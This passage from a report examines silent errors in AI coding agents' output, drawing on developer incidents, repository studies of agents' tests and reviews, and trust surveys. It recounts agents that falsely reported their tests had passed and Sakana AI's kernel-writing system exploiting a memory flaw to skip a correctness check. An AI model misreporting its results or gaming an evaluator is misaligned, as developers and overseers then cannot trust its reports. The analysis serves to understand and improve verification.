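| A manual check of rejected code against the request, with uncertain cases counted separately | 100 rejected patches sorted by type of error, with no category for correct or uncertain patches |

A report should also state whether the check needed a reference patch, because a developer with an unresolved issue doesn't have one. All the SWE-bench re-gradings above needed one.

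## Reports from everyday use: incidents, repositories and surveys

Researchers can show that accepted code is wrong because they have hidden tests or a reference patch. Most developers have neither, so evidence from everyday work comes from people who happened to notice an error, public records of code and reviews, and surveys.

### Two agents rename a job

Many teams use continuous integration (CI), a service that runs a project's checks on a separate server whenever someone opens a pull request (a proposed change).

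The developer Dan Holloran runs a group of coding agents on several web projects. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) describes two agents that made the same change on the same day. Each restructured the file that lists the jobs CI runs, and renamed a job in it. Some of the project's tests check the job names in that file, so they failed after the change. Both agents still reported that the linter and the tests had passed and that the work was ready for review. CI rejected both changes within minutes.

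When Holloran asked the first agent how it had checked the tests, it said it had read only the end of the output. A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, but this one is plausible because the end of a long test run doesn't always show the failure. The second agent's report was also wrong and equally confident.

If the failures were there in the output, these were false reports and not silent errors in the strict sense. Several of Holloran's other cases fit that sense better, because the agents ran real checks that really passed. CI or a trial deployment then ran different ones:

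| Check that passed | Outside check that failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary linter | A stricter linter that only CI runs | Duplicated code, in 2 of 7 pull requests in one batch |
| Linters and the full test suite | A type checker that covers every file | A mock object of the wrong type in a test |
| Linter and tests, which read the source files directly | A production build, which moves files around | An import that pointed to the wrong place |
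| 3,933 tests on version 24 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser | The same tests on version 26 | A cookie that should have expired |

The cookie failure may come from the tests rather than the application. They use a simulated browser that should delete the cookie immediately but keeps it if the program reads it within the same millisecond. Only the newer version of Node was fast enough for that to happen. So a rejection by CI doesn't always mean the agent's code is wrong.

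Holloran now makes the agents run the same commands as CI and copy the test runner's summary line, such as `Tests 3933 passed (3933)`, into their reports. Holloran can compare that line with CI's log in a few seconds. This is a good defence against careless reading, but it doesn't help if the tests are wrong, or if the agent edits the code after the run, as happened in 15 of the failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues labelled.

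### Counting attempts as successes

CI caught Holloran's errors before anyone used the code. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, Roland Leth (2026), a developer who works with Claude Code, describes an error that was already live on his website. A feature that notifies search engines when a page changes reported how many pages it had submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the outside service was rejecting all of them. Leth found this only while looking for something else.

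A function like this one would behave in the same way:

```python
def notify(pages, service):
    submitted = 0
    for page in pages:
        service.post(page)      # ignores the reply
        submitted += 1
    return submitted

def test_notify():
    assert notify(["/a", "/b"], FakeService()) == 2
```

The test passes, and would still pass if the fake service rejected both pages, because the function never checks the reply. An agent that tried the finished feature on the live site would also see a believable number. To expose the error, a test must expect a result of 0 when the service rejects a page.

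In the same week, a control for clearing saved copies of pages reported success for page names that didn't exist. Leth's notes for that quarter list three features with this kind of defect. On another of Leth's projects, a new safety check made one operation 22 times slower. The tests compared results, not speed, and caught the slowdown only because one happened to have a time limit.

### Sakana AI's fast kernels

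A faulty check can also mislead a research team. In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Evaluation code tested whether each kernel was correct and how fast it ran. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

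Within the month, Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels skip the correctness check. Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluation code and began to revise its paper.

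This kind of exploit can work if the evaluator computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory, and the kernel then receives the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing would then appear to return the right answer very quickly.

This is closer to tampering than to an honest mistake, although nothing in the statement suggests that the system meant to deceive anyone. It was searching for speed, and skipping the work is fastest if the check doesn't catch it. The evaluation code was not a fully external check, because the kernels could affect what it measured. The first acceptance check for BOBA-Bench's environments had the same weakness.

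Cases like these show that a mechanism occurs in real work, and they often describe it in more detail than a large study could. They can't give a rate, because nobody counted the changes that went right. Leth lists three faulty features but doesn't say how many features shipped that quarter, and Holloran's 2 of 7 comes from a single batch.

### Tests that agents add to open-source projects

Public repositories provide much larger samples. AIDev is a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, with labels that separate agents' work from people's. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, used it to compare 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. A program read the Python code and counted certain patterns:

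| What the program counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised assertions that check a specific result | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Files that test an input of zero | 27.7% | 11.2% |
| Files that test an empty collection | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Files that test a null input | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Files that test a negative number | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Warning signs of flakiness per file | 0.44 | 0.30 |

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Warning signs include random numbers, the current time and file access, though a test can have legitimate reasons to use any of these. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run samples of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but they don't report what proportion were confirmed as flaky.

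Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that the results for assertions in the agents' and people's files cannot be validly compared directly. The program recognised assertions in only 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the people's, because it looks for named methods such as `assertRaises`, while tests for pytest normally use Python's plain `assert`.

The 0.0% for negative numbers is far more likely to reflect a fault in the measurement than, as they interpret it, a blind spot that agents and people share. Their published rules search for a single constant with the value −1, but Python's parser represents `-1` as a minus sign applied to the number 1. The rules would therefore find no negative numbers even if every test used one. Shi and colleagues, using a different method, did find negative numbers in model-written tests for Java.

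The results for zero, null and empty collections are more credible, and they count against the idea that agents test only the most ordinary inputs. But the comparison does not adjust for file length, and a longer file has more chances to include each input. The program also detects an unusual input only if it appears directly in a function call, so it misses inputs that the test first stores in a variable, which people may do more often than agents. Above all, the study did not check whether the tests expected the right answers.

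### Who reviews agents' pull requests

An agent's faulty tests matter less if a person examines the change afterwards. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for signs of this in AIDev, in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories:

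| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' and other people's pull requests almost equally often. The low figure of 15.9% in the first column therefore seems to be due more to which repositories use agents than to how developers treat an agent's code.

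By Duma and colleagues' counts, people left about 43 direct review comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' work and 2% of those on people's work. An instruction can follow a careful reading of the code, and a direct comment can be as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so this difference doesn't prove that people reviewed agents' work less thoroughly.

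The study counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and approved it. It doesn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes or examine whether reviewers found errors. The 41% reviewed only by agents is still concerning, because the ten model reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were right only 53% of the time.

In a larger study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more faults, that reviewers were more careful, or that asking an agent for another revision is easier than asking a colleague.

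### What developers report about trust and checking

Surveys can cover private projects, which repository studies miss. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but the kinds of checks they described were largely the same for both. This agrees with Duma and colleagues' finding of similar participation, though people may not review code the way they say they do.

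The largest recent survey is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. One question asked how far people trust what AI tools and agents produce for them at work. The 14,304 people who answered it chose one of these options:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
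| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. The figures are not comparable, because the answer options changed. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives that year's figure as 33%, down from 43% a year earlier. Someone who distrusts the accuracy of AI code but checks it carefully could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as part of the 87% in 2026.

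The sample isn't random either. Our World in Data notes that people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. The number of responses also fell by more than a third from the 49,009 that ADTmag (2026) reports for 2025, so the mix of developers may have changed.

Developers who chose the most popular answer said their trust depends on whether verification is easy. They can miss silent errors if they treat a passing test run as enough verification. The question did not cover how or how often they verify.

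In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which makes the code scanner SonarQube, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). The words "fully" and "always" set strict thresholds. Someone who checks nine changes out of ten belongs to the other 52%, and few careful developers would fully trust a colleague's code either. Sonar also sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if readers see a gap between distrust and checking.

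A survey by the publisher LeadDev has a similar sponsor, the code review company CodeRabbit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure may include organisations where a person also reviews the code. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% worked in organisations with clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

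DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, ran its latest annual survey in June and July 2025. Google (2025) reported that 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Google Cloud (2025) reported that the survey also linked greater use of AI to less stable software delivery. Delivery stability is closer to a measure of results than trust is, but the link is a correlation, and the instability includes problems unrelated to silent errors.

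DORA's 2026 guide to calculating the return on investment in AI uses the term "verification tax" for one of the early costs of adopting AI (Google, 2026). The guide does not measure how much checking takes place, and the DORA team warns readers to treat its calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

### Errors that nobody notices

All of this evidence undercounts silent errors, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Developers' incident accounts and repository records include only faults that someone has found, and neither Jhanglani and colleagues nor Duma and colleagues looked for undiscovered bugs in the code. Survey respondents can judge AI tools only by the mistakes they know about, so rising trust could mean that the tools make fewer mistakes or that developers notice fewer of them.

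The undercount also varies by type of error. People notice a crash immediately, while Leth's feature could have kept displaying its false count for years. A security flaw may stay hidden until an attacker uses it. Bug reports therefore overrepresent crashes relative to plausible wrong results.

Recent code looks better than it is for the same reason. Suppose that agents leave 100 silent errors in a company's code every month, and that each error has a 5% chance of being found in any given month. The company will have found about 5 of a month's errors after one month and about 46 after a year, since 1 − 0.95^12 is about 0.46. Someone who compared month-old code with year-old code by their known bugs would think that the newer code had about a ninth as many errors, although both began with 100. If the company had switched to a new model in between, that person would wrongly credit the model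 with the difference.

Comparisons between teams can also mislead when one team finds a larger share of its errors. A team that finds 80% of its 20 errors reports 16, while a team that finds 10% of its 60 errors reports 6, so the second team looks better despite making three times as many errors. Holloran has many failures to describe partly because CI runs checks that the agents had skipped. The same agents would have seemed more reliable in a project without CI.

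Some published figures may be too high, because CI can reject correct code and companies that sell checking tools have a reason to emphasise problems. A less biased estimate would require running outside tests on a random sample of accepted changes, whether or not anyone had complained about them.
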